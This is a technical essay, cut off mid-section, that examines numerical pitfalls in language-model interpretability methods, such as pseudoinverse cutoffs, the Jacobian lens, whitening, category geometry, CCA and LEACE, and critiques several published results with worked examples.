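Going from rank 2 to rank 3 removes a mismatch only 3 percent as long as o′ − o, but makes the edit almost ten times longer. The linear map is accurate only near the vectors used to build it, so such a long edit may push s to where the map is inaccurate. An edit with too low a rank may change the object too little. Success should therefore peak at an intermediate rank that varies between relations, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rank used.

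Accurate predictions of the model's answers are also weak evidence that the inverse is accurate, because directions with tiny singular values hardly affect predictions. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) compressed collections of these maps heavily without a significant loss of accuracy. Much of the detail in each W is therefore unnecessary for predicting objects, but it could dominate a full inverse.

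### Fitting one matrix per layer

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, summarise each layer by a single matrix. They collect the vectors entering layer i as the rows of H_i and those leaving it as the rows of H_(i+1), subtract the means, and compute

T_i = H_i⁺ H_(i+1).

This is the least-squares fit. They then count the singular values of T_i that exceed 0.00001 times the largest. They call this count the effective rank, though it is a numerical rank in the sense used here.

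Fu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, RoBERTa-base, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 2,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 512 tokens. They report using mixed precision for all experiments in the main text, but float32 for the fits in an appendix. In GPT-2, the count was 740 out of 768 at layer 1, fell to 323 at layer 3, and recovered to 756 at layer 11. They conclude that models which predict the next token compress information in their middle layers and then expand it. RoBERTa, which fills in missing words using text on both sides, showed no such dip.

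They also compared the plain pseudoinverse with three regularised fits: ridge regression (damped least squares), the related elastic net, and truncated singular value decomposition, which discards small singular values.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Condition number of the fitted map | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 0.0007 | 372 million | 43.9 |
| Ridge | 0.0011 | 41 million | 86.8 |
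| Elastic net | 0.0011 | 15 million | 52.5 |
| Truncated SVD | 0.4365 | 323 million | 39.6 |

Float32 can't reliably resolve a condition number much above 17 million, so the smallest singular value behind the first figure is probably rounding error. Fu and colleagues also resampled their data 20 times, and the confidence interval for the condition number spanned two orders of magnitude. They reasonably conclude that it is a poor measure for characterising layers, but its instability is also a sign that the fit may be unreliable. The fit's sensitivity depends on the condition number of H_i, which the paper doesn't report.

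### Why a small residual does not vindicate the fit

Fu and colleagues defend the pseudoinverse by arguing that it has the lowest reconstruction error, that it preserves the true effective rank, and that its high condition number reflects the complexity of the data. The lowest error is not evidence of accuracy, because least squares always gives the lowest error of any linear map on the data used for fitting, even if its advantage comes entirely from fitting noise.

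For example, take three observations with inputs (1, 0), (0, 0.0001) and (0, 0). The input matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.0001. Suppose the true map is the identity, but the second output coordinate has an error of 0.001 in the second and third observations. Least squares then estimates the entry that maps the second coordinate to itself as 0.0011/0.0001 = 11 instead of 1. The fitted map still has a smaller residual norm than the true map (0.001 versus 0.0014).

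Ridge regression with a damping of 0.000001 estimates the same entry as about 0.11. This is also wrong, because the inputs contain almost no information about that direction, but the error is 0.89 instead of 10. Its residual is 0.0015, so choosing the method with the smallest residual would give the worst estimate.

Testing on new text of the same kind would barely reveal the mistake either. If the second coordinate still varies by about 0.0001, an error of 10 in the map changes predictions by only 0.001. On text where that coordinate varied by 0.1, the same error would change predictions by about 1. For a method that interprets the matrix itself, a better test is to fit the matrix on two separate halves of the data and compare the entries or singular values.

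### Could the compression come from the fit?

In the example, the fitted map has singular values of 1 and 11 instead of 1 and 1. CAST sets its threshold relative to the largest singular value, so if noise inflates that value, the threshold rises and fewer of the other singular values pass it. A noisy fit could therefore look like compression. The effective rank nearly doubled under ridge regression, which is consistent with this explanation. Fu and colleagues interpret the change as regularisation inflating the rank, but that assumes the unregularised value is correct.

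The paper's layer-by-layer figures for GPT-2 suggest a different cause for the dip, though the paper does not test this inference. At layer 3, the difference between the largest and smallest singular values was 4.56 times the mean of all 768. But 445 of these were practically zero, so the largest was only about twice the average of the other 323, and no single inflated value dominated.

Fu and colleagues also report the entropy of the singular values. The exponential of this entropy is the entropy version of effective rank, which equals the plain count of singular values only when all those counted are equal.

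| GPT-2 layer | Singular values above the threshold | Exponential of the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 683 | 503 |
| 1 | 740 | 645 |
| 3 | 323 | 320 |
| 5 | 384 | 380 |
| 7 | 468 | 459 |
| 9 | 628 | 614 |
| 11 | 756 | 713 |

The two measures nearly agree from layer 3 to layer 9, so the singular values must be almost equal up to some point and then drop sharply. The reported decay rates also fit this pattern. A spectrum with 323 equal values followed by 445 values 100 million times smaller would have a fitted decay rate of 0.035, and Fu and colleagues report 0.03. If the values fell steadily at a rate of 0.03, the exponential of the entropy would be only about 90.

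A pseudoinverse with a cutoff produces this kind of spectrum. If it discards 445 directions of H_i, then at most 323 singular values of T_i would be nonzero in exact arithmetic, and the rest are rounding errors. The count would then measure how many input directions the cutoff kept, rather than how much the layer compressed them.

PyTorch's default cutoff for the pseudoinverse grows with the larger dimension of the matrix, which here is the number of tokens. With 2,000 passages of 100 to 512 tokens, H_i has between 200,000 and about a million rows, so the default cutoff in float32 is between 2 and 12 percent of the largest singular value. Collecting more data raises it further. Outlier dimensions make the largest singular value much bigger than the rest, so many ordinary directions could fall below the cutoff in layers where outliers are strong. Fu and colleagues don't state which cutoff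 they used.

This explanation would also explain two of their other results. The dip disappeared when they replaced the activations with random cosine features, which are bounded, so no outlier can dominate. They instead attribute the disappearance to nonlinear processing that preserves more dimensions. RoBERTa, which had no dip, normalises the residual stream after every block, which limits how large an outlier can grow.

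However, a separate test of the counting threshold fits these results less well. With 500 samples, the count at layer 3 fell from 507 at a threshold of 10^−8 to 64 at a threshold of 0.1, which indicates that the spectrum declines gradually. So the same layer of the same model had differently shaped spectra in two runs. The average effective rank was also inconsistent, at about 561 in the layer-by-layer results, 392 in the threshold test, 44 in the comparison of methods and about 27 in the resampling test.

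The dip appeared in all 20 resamples, but it could still come from a pseudoinverse cutoff that discards too many directions, because such a cutoff would discard nearly the same ones each time. A simple check is to print how many singular values of H_i the pseudoinverse kept at each layer, then repeat the fit in float64 with several cutoffs.

CAST also contains a simpler error that raises no warning. It measures inequality among singular values with the Gini coefficient, which lies between 0 and 1 for nonnegative numbers, but every value reported for GPT-2 is negative. The formula requires the singular values to be sorted from smallest to largest, and sorting them the other way reverses the sign. Fu and colleagues still describe coefficients approaching 1 as indicating highly concentrated singular values.

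### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also replace part of a model with one matrix, but they compute it from derivatives, not by fitting. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an intermediate vector disposes a model to produce. Write h_(ℓ,t) for the vector at layer ℓ and position t. For each layer, they compute

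J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t),

where the average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To interpret a vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result, and apply the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate vectors.

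Reading a vector this way requires no inverse, so a small singular value in J_ℓ shrinks a direction and can't magnify noise. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations follow a normal distribution with an invertible covariance, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope (the covariance of outputs and inputs times the inverse covariance of the inputs). Averaging derivatives would then give the same matrix as a fit like CAST's, without inverting anything.

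The average Jacobian and the best linear map can differ when activations aren't normally distributed. Suppose y = h³. If h is standard normal, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but y always equals h, so the slope is 1. Yan and colleagues found that the gap between the average Jacobian and the best linear map in Qwen3-8B shrank towards the final layers. They suggest that the larger gap in early layers explains the lens's poor results there.

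Yan and colleagues also show that the average depends heavily on a few pairs of positions with very large Jacobians. The lens was better at identifying correct intermediate concepts when it used only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest Jacobians, so the rest apparently add noise.

Averaging also changes the singular values. In the previous section, two perfectly conditioned updates added up to a singular matrix, and Jacobians from different prompts can cancel in the same way. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of their average in four open models. The averages differed clearly from the individual matrices.

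Ostrow and colleagues derive that, for a unit vector v and the average matrix J_ℓ, the length of J_ℓv is the product of three numbers: the average size of v's effect on the final layer, the consistency of that effect across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. When v is a right singular vector, this length is its singular value, which can therefore be small because v's effect is weak or because the effect is strong but differs between prompts. A low effective rank for J_ℓ would thus not show that the later layers ignore most directions.

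Singular values also don't measure how much of the variance in the activations a direction explains. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the average can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of it. This is compatible with a result from Gurnee and colleagues, who split Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for various concepts into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part contained a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed which item the model named far more often than swapping the remainder did.

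### Splitting an activation into overlapping directions

The J-lens assigns every token a direction, and there are many more tokens than dimensions. An activation therefore has infinitely many decompositions into these directions. For example, given the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), the vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 1.414 times the third. If each direction stands for a word, the same vector can be read as the first two words together or as the third word alone.

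Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a nonnegative combination of a few directions, usually at most 25. These constraints narrow the choice, but the resulting list still depends on the limit and on the search algorithm, which adds directions step by step. When several tokens have nearly parallel directions, a small change in the activation can change which ones the algorithm selects. The list is best treated as one of several possible good descriptions of the activation.

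The concept swap uses a pseudoinverse of just two directions, v_s and v_t. It writes the activation's component in their plane as c_s v_s + c_t v_t and exchanges the two coefficients. If the directions are nearly parallel, the coefficients are very sensitive to small changes. The swap is still well behaved if v_s and v_t have equal length, because it is then a reflection, which preserves every vector's length.

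Swapping a vector's coefficients along two directions of unequal length can make the vector much longer. With v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (2, 0.01), the coefficients of (0, 1) are −200 and 100. Swapping them gives (−300, −2), which is about 300 times as long as the original. Scaling both directions to length 1 before the swap avoids this.

The experiments suggest that numerical problems did not dominate the published results. Swapping J-lens vectors put the intended item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials, and an edit made mostly of magnified noise would be unlikely to do that so often.

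### A failed replication on GPT-2

An amateur researcher tested the J-lens on two small models and found that the logit lens did better. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction across 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, even though that task should suit it better. In GPT-2 small, it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did.

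The implementation passed two checks. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the network with a relative error below 0.000001. The second check required float64, because GPT-2's late-layer vectors are so large that float32 lost the small differences. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, reports agreement to within about 1 to 2 percent on a similar check.

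The first fit used only 30 text sequences, compared with the original 1,000 prompts, but refitting on 150 hardly changed the result. The skip_first setting, which apparently controls how many initial token positions the average leaves out, had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 32 improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still performed better at every layer.

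The results are stronger evidence about GPT-2 than about the method in general, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues also report that J-lens readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of a model. Ranking the next token doesn't test whether the lens can identify concepts that a model is using but isn't about to output.

The researcher also describes two mistakes. The first was relying on ranks without accounting for token frequency. A lens can achieve good ranks by always predicting commas and other frequent tokens. Both lenses add an offset to their scores, and this offset correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing it made both lenses' ranks much worse, though the logit lens remained ahead.

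The second mistake was assuming that the largest entries of J_ℓ are the most meaningful. Keeping only the largest 1 percent made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but the lens produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

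## Random baselines for methods that whiten the data

Whitening subtracts the mean from each data vector and multiplies the result by C^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix C, so that every direction has a variance of one. Researchers whiten vectors to compare concepts or networks, erase information and train probes. But whitening can produce regular patterns from random data, so a pattern in whitened vectors is little evidence of structure until researchers run the same procedure on data that lack that structure.

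### Why the least certain directions gain the most

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and each direction contains rounding error with a standard deviation of 0.007. The error is about 0.1 percent of a typical vector's length. After whitening, the error has a standard deviation of 0.0007 along the first direction and 0.7 along the second, where it makes up about half the variance.

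Estimating C from limited data makes the problem worse. If the true covariance is the identity and there are twice as many samples as dimensions, new data whitened with the estimate has a variance of about 12 in the direction with the smallest estimated eigenvalue.

Whitening also changes how much each direction contributes to a vector's length. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, note that after whitening, the k directions with the most variance always account for k/d of the average squared length, where d is the number of dimensions. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, the top 95 of 768 directions account for 66 percent of the squared length before whitening and 12 percent after.

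### Cosine similarity depends on the basis

One reason to whiten is that cosine similarity, the usual measure of similarity, depends on the choice of coordinates. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is 0, but multiplying both second coordinates by 0.1 raises it to 0.98. Such a rescaling need not change the network's behavior, because applying WD⁻¹ to Dh gives the same result as applying W to h for any invertible matrix D.

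In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such matrices into two small trained image classifiers without changing any predictions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of nearest neighbours before and after had an overlap score of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either. For lists of ten, that score means about 8.4 neighbours stayed the same and about 16 percent changed. Cain misreads it as meaning that roughly 28 percent changed. In the other classifier, a D with a condition number of 20 changed the nearest neighbour of about 37 percent of images.

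A transformer doesn't allow this freedom everywhere. RMSNorm depends on a vector's length, for example, so stretching the residual stream would normally change the model's behaviour. Cain acknowledges that normalisation layers and residual pathways may restrict the choice of basis. However, one can insert any invertible matrix between the last normalisation layer and the unembedding matrix, and cancel it by multiplying the unembedding by its inverse.

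### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a way to choose the basis at this point. Let λ be the model's final vector for some text and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all probabilities unchanged. A training objective that depends only on these probabilities therefore can't determine which vectors count as orthogonal.

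Park and colleagues add the principle that two concepts should be orthogonal if they are causally separable, meaning that they can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change in both ways at once. They also assume that a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary has uncorrelated values for any two causally separable concepts.

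Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts whose vectors form a basis, and put these vectors in the columns of a matrix G. Park and colleagues prove that GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is then a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Nothing in the theory fixes those d entries, so they set them all to 1. This gives the causal inner product

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

which is the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors. It has a real advantage over cosine similarity in the original coordinates. If every γ is multiplied by A, the covariance changes in a way that exactly cancels A, so the result doesn't depend on the basis.

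In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 27 concepts, such as male-to-female and singular-to-plural, by averaging differences between paired words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. Most exceptions were pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms or language pairs.

They also added Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the male-to-female vector to the model's final vector. After "Long live the", this made "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the relative scores of "King" and "king". The second result isn't independent evidence, though. The change in the score difference between "King" and "king" is proportional to the causal inner product of the male-to-female vector with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. If those vectors are nearly orthogonal under that inner product, the change must be near zero.

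The method is still in use. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to concepts across languages, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a way to unify several definitions of a linear concept.

### Hierarchies and simplices

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to categories such as "animal". Ideally, every animal token has the same positive dot product with the animal vector, so that pushing the model towards animals doesn't favour some animals over others, and every other token has a dot product of zero. They prove that if such vectors exist, the mammal vector minus the animal vector is orthogonal to the animal vector. A set of categories such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish forms a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or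 tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

They tested this on Gemma-2B, a Google model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and included 593 groups of nouns with at least 50 tokens each. After whitening the whole vocabulary, they estimated each category's vector by multiplying its average token vector by a pseudoinverse of the covariance of the category's token vectors.

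This second inversion is much riskier than the first, because 50 tokens vary in at most 49 of the 2,048 directions. Park and colleagues made the matrix invertible with shrinkage, a kind of damping whose strength is set from the data, but the directions in which the sample doesn't vary still get the largest weight. The tokens used for the estimate would therefore line up with the result for almost any group of words, so a meaningful test needs other tokens from the category.

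On average, new words from a category scored as expected on the category's vector, while random tokens scored near zero. This agreement disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. The shuffled baseline shows that the category vectors generalise to new words, but not that the orthogonality or the simplices are meaningful.

### The same geometry from random concepts

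Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) challenge both results in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality and also formed simplices. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. An untrained, random unembedding matrix gave the same geometry.

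Their proof has two cases. If the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, they argue, whitening makes all the token vectors orthogonal, and the hierarchy theorem holds for any grouping of tokens. For example, if six tokens have orthogonal vectors of length 1 and the first three are called "bleggs", the average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). If a subcategory contains only the first token, that token's vector minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is orthogonal to the average.

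Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal. But Golechha and colleagues point out that the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B. The theorem should therefore hold approximately for made-up categories too.

This part of their argument treats the whitened tokens as random, but an identity stated by Ahnouch and Elaachak gives a similar result for any tokens. After whitening, the average of (g·v)² over all token vectors g is 1 for every unit vector v, and the average squared length of g is d. The squared cosine between g and v therefore averages exactly 1/d when tokens are weighted by their squared length. Whitening leads to typical cosines near 0.022 in Gemma-2B, whatever the model learned. The identity constrains only averages, so particular groups of tokens can still have large cosines.

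The simplices are even weaker evidence, because any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in a plane. Golechha and colleagues add that another random vector would almost never fall inside such a shape.

### What the original authors replied

The original authors agreed that their first version lacked baselines, and they added several. In one, they paired each category with a random parent category. The difference between child and parent was then no longer orthogonal to the parent, as we should expect if high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. If child and parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, they are nearly orthogonal, but the child minus the parent has a cosine of about −0.71 with the parent.

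Shuffled unembeddings, however, still gave orthogonality when every token in the child category also belonged to the parent. A calculation with plain averages shows why. Suppose the tokens are orthogonal vectors of length 1, the parent is the average of N tokens, and the child is the average of some of those tokens. The parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are both 1/N, so the child minus the parent is orthogonal to the parent for any categories nested this way.

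The paper therefore split the data so that a child and its parent shared no tokens. The shuffled vectors were then no longer orthogonal, because in random data such a child and parent have a dot product near zero, which is too small for the theorem to hold. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, so the vectors for mammals and for other animals must have something in common in the trained model.

In their reply, the original authors also dispute the emotion result. The critics' plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When the original authors estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. Joy and sadness are therefore neither orthogonal nor opposite in this basis, possibly because both are emotions. The original authors argue that some texts make both words more likely, so the two vectors need not be opposites. The critics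 still worry about what this means for steering, where researchers add a vector to push a model towards one concept and away from another.

The authors answered that their contribution was to define category vectors with a length, from which the simplices follow. In theory, a category's tokens should cluster at its corner of the simplex, though the authors acknowledge that real tokens are somewhat dispersed. Checking for that clustering would be a better test than checking for the shape. A reader who repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but they were smaller than those for animals.

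The hierarchical structure thus seems to be real, but it could arise without a special mechanism for representing hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet appear together more often in text. They prove that, under this assumption, the main directions of variation in simple word embeddings separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. They found this order in word2vec, an older method based on word co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Shuffling can't rule out their explanation, because it destroys the effects of co-occurrence along with those of any special mechanism.

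Orthogonality can also serve a function. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that it is necessary for simple classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work reliably on all the others. In several image models, the degree of this structure correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations. This correlation is more informative than orthogonality alone, because orthogonality is expected both under their theory and by chance.

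### Why whitening turns a small sample into a simplex

The critics' proof for models with few tokens needs a small correction. A set of n vectors spans at most n − 1 dimensions once we subtract their mean, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal. They form a regular simplex instead, in which every pair of points is the same distance apart.

To see this, put n vectors of dimension d, minus their mean, in the rows of a matrix X. Assume that n is at most d + 1 and that subtracting the mean is the only source of dependence, so X has rank n − 1. Write X = USVᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values. U then has n rows and n − 1 columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The covariance is XᵀX/(n − 1) = VS²Vᵀ/(n − 1), and the pseudoinverse of its square root is √(n − 1) VS⁻¹Vᵀ. Whitening therefore gives

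Z = USVᵀ · √(n − 1) VS⁻¹Vᵀ = √(n − 1) UVᵀ.

The singular values have cancelled. The dot products between the whitened vectors are the entries of ZZᵀ = (n − 1)UUᵀ. Each column of X sums to zero, so the columns of U are all perpendicular to the vector of ones. There are n − 1 of them, so they span every direction perpendicular to it, and UUᵀ is the projection onto those directions. Writing J for the n-by-n matrix of ones, we get

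ZZᵀ = (n − 1)(I − J/n).

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity as a step in a proof about classifiers. It means that every whitened vector has squared length (n − 1)²/n and that any two have a dot product of −(n − 1)/n. The distance between any two is therefore √(2(n − 1)) and their cosine is −1/(n − 1), so all these values depend on the original data only through n.

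Whitening the points (0, 0), (1000, 0) and (1000, 1) gives an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Similarly, whitening the vectors of 1,000 prompts in a model of width 4,096 leaves every pair about 44.7 apart with a cosine of −0.001. Two paraphrases are then as far apart as a recipe and a legal contract, unless the pseudoinverse's cutoff removes the small difference between the paraphrases. Clustering or nearest-neighbour search on these vectors would return arbitrary results without raising an error. Estimating the covariance from separate text means the distances are no longer forced to be equal, but the estimate needs many more samples than dimensions to be accurate.

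### Perfect similarity between unrelated networks

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Verma and colleagues use to align heads, is also a common way to compare two networks. Both networks process the same n inputs, and CCA finds a direction in each network's activations so that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions in the same way, requiring their projections to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is equivalent to whitening both sets of activations and taking the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ as the correlations, where U₁ and U₂ are the matrices U for the two networks.

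If n − 1 is no larger than either network's width, and both samples have rank n − 1, then the columns of U₁ and the columns of U₂ both span the space of all lists of n numbers that sum to zero. U₁ᵀU₂ is then a rotation or reflection, and all n − 1 correlations equal 1, so CCA would give a perfect similarity score even when comparing a language model with a table of random numbers.

The problem persists with somewhat larger samples. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of width 768, each layer spans 768 of the 999 available dimensions. The two spaces must overlap in at least 537 dimensions, so at least 537 of the 768 correlations are exactly 1. With 10,000 inputs, independent random data still gives an average squared correlation of about 0.08, which is the baseline for comparing a real result.

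Cain recommends similarity measures that don't change under invertible maps, such as CCA, but this invariance also causes the failure. When n is at most d + 1, an invertible map combined with a shift can turn any independent sample into any other, so a measure that is invariant to such maps can't distinguish them. Simon Kornblith and colleagues pointed out this limitation in 2019 when they proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between examples in the two networks. Linear CKA is invariant to rotations but not to stretching, so it avoids this failure, but like cosine similarity it depends on the basis.

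### Erasing a concept

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes a concept such as gender from a model's activations. It whitens the activations, finds the directions in which they covary with the concept, projects those directions out, and reverses the whitening. When whitening magnifies a direction, it does less harm here than in a study of geometry, because reversing the whitening shrinks the direction again.

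After the LEACE edit, the activations have no covariance with the concept. The average activation is the same for every value of the concept, and no linear classifier trained on the activations with a standard loss can predict the concept better than a constant prediction. Among all linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the edit, but only approximately on new text. It doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, including the model's own later layers.

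Because the covariance may be singular, LEACE whitens with a pseudoinverse, whose cutoff determines which directions the edit can change. Discarding a direction with no variance is harmless, since it contains nothing to erase. But if the cutoff discards a direction with small, nonzero variance, the edit leaves that direction unchanged, and a linear probe may still detect the concept there.

This is a realistic risk in float32. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are squared standard deviations, so at width 4,096 PyTorch's default cutoff removes every direction whose standard deviation is less than about 2 percent of the largest. If one outlier coordinate has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, the cutoff would discard all the others, and LEACE would edit only the outlier. In float64, all of them would remain. A new linear probe trained on the edited activations would reveal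 the failure.

If the cutoff is too low, directions that contain only rounding error can correlate with the concept by chance, and the edit will then use them to determine how much to remove from each activation. This does little harm on the fitting data, but it can make the edit less accurate on new text.

### When whitening helps a probe

Giving more weight to directions with little variance can also be useful. Holstege and colleagues study linear probes trained on data with a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but not in general. In the Waterbirds benchmark, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a probe can score well by detecting water.

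Standard training favours such shortcuts if they vary a lot. Among classifiers that separate the training examples, it tends towards the one with the smallest weights. This classifier minimises the sum of v_k²/λ_k, where v_k is the weight on the k-th whitened direction and λ_k is that direction's original variance. If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird's shape has a variance of 1, a whitened weight on the background adds 1/25 as much to the sum as the same weight on the shape. If the data are whitened before training, the two weights add the same amount.

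On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. When they combined whitening with three existing methods for avoiding shortcuts, the gains were mostly on Waterbirds, and one of the methods did 0.8 points worse on MultiNLI.

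Whitening therefore helps when the shortcut has a large variance and the useful feature has a smaller one. Whitening also needs a reliable covariance estimate, so Holstege and colleagues use shrinkage to avoid inflating uninformative directions. In their theorem about artificial data without shrinkage, the squared weight on noise is about 50 times as large when there are 1 percent more noise features than samples as when there are twice as many noise features as samples.

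In the same artificial setting, whitening works even though there are more features than samples, which makes the whitened training examples form a regular simplex. With the values used in the simulations, the theorem gives a weight of about 0.97 on the useful feature and 0.004 on the shortcut. This is possible because the probe, converted back to the original coordinates, is X⁺y, the pseudoinverse of the data times the labels. The whitening matrix retains the information about the data's shape that the whitened examples lose. Accuracy on new examples also tests a probe directly, whereas a claim about geometry needs a separate baseline.

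### Clones with the same covariance

Some researchers use the squared length of a whitened embedding to measure how unusual an image or caption is. The squared length would give the likelihood if whitened embeddings were normally distributed, and these researchers support that assumption by observing that the coordinates look normal. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that this evidence is weak, because projections of high-dimensional data often look normal even when the data as a whole are not.

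They also found that a published agreement between theory and measurement would have occurred with any data. Whitening a sample with its own covariance makes the average squared length equal d, so the variance of the lengths must be d − m², where m is the average length. The earlier researchers had used the measured m in this formula to get their theoretical standard deviation for images, 3.96, which is why it matched the measured 3.94. For normally distributed data with 768 dimensions, the correct standard deviation is 0.71.

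Ahnouch and Elaachak used a clone as their baseline, an artificial dataset drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real data. They estimated the whitening matrix from half of each dataset and applied it to the other half. After whitening, the lengths of CLIP's image embeddings had a standard deviation of 5.99, compared with 1.02 for the clone. Across six image models, the standard deviation for the real embeddings was 5.9 to 7.6 times the clone's, so none of the models produced normally distributed embeddings.

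When Ahnouch and Elaachak split the data, an image's whitened length had a correlation of −0.45 with how closely its vector aligned with the main direction of variation. The correlation almost vanished when they instead whitened the same embeddings with the embeddings' own covariance. Whitening can therefore hide real structure as well as create false structure.

The results also suggest that low-variance directions are not pure noise. One test used a version of CLIP to distinguish ordinary photographs from other kinds of images, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The whitened length scored 0.895, its low-variance part alone scored 0.896, and its high-variance part scored 0.414. The length is therefore good for ranking images by how unusual they are, but it is a poor estimate of probability, since a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary images flagged 31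 percent.

A clone preserves only the data's mean and covariance, so it can't reproduce other features, such as a few unusually long vectors. For claims about token categories, shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a stricter baseline, because it keeps every vector and changes only which token each one belongs to.

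## Perturbation tests of eigenvalues and singular vectors

Researchers often interpret a weight matrix by checking whether its eigenvalues are positive or by listing the tokens most strongly associated with its singular vectors. Neither method computes an inverse, but the stability of the eigenvalues depends on the inverse of a matrix of eigenvectors, and the stability of the singular vectors depends on the reciprocal of the gap between neighbouring singular values. A natural test of stability is to change the weights slightly and repeat the analysis.

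### Copying scores

Multiplying a head's value-output product by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a token-by-token matrix, which describes how attending to each token changes every token's score. If a combination of tokens is an eigenvector of this matrix with a positive eigenvalue, attending to it raises the scores of the same combination. Elhage and colleagues therefore took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head copies what it attends to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

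The usual summary is the copying score,

s = Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|,

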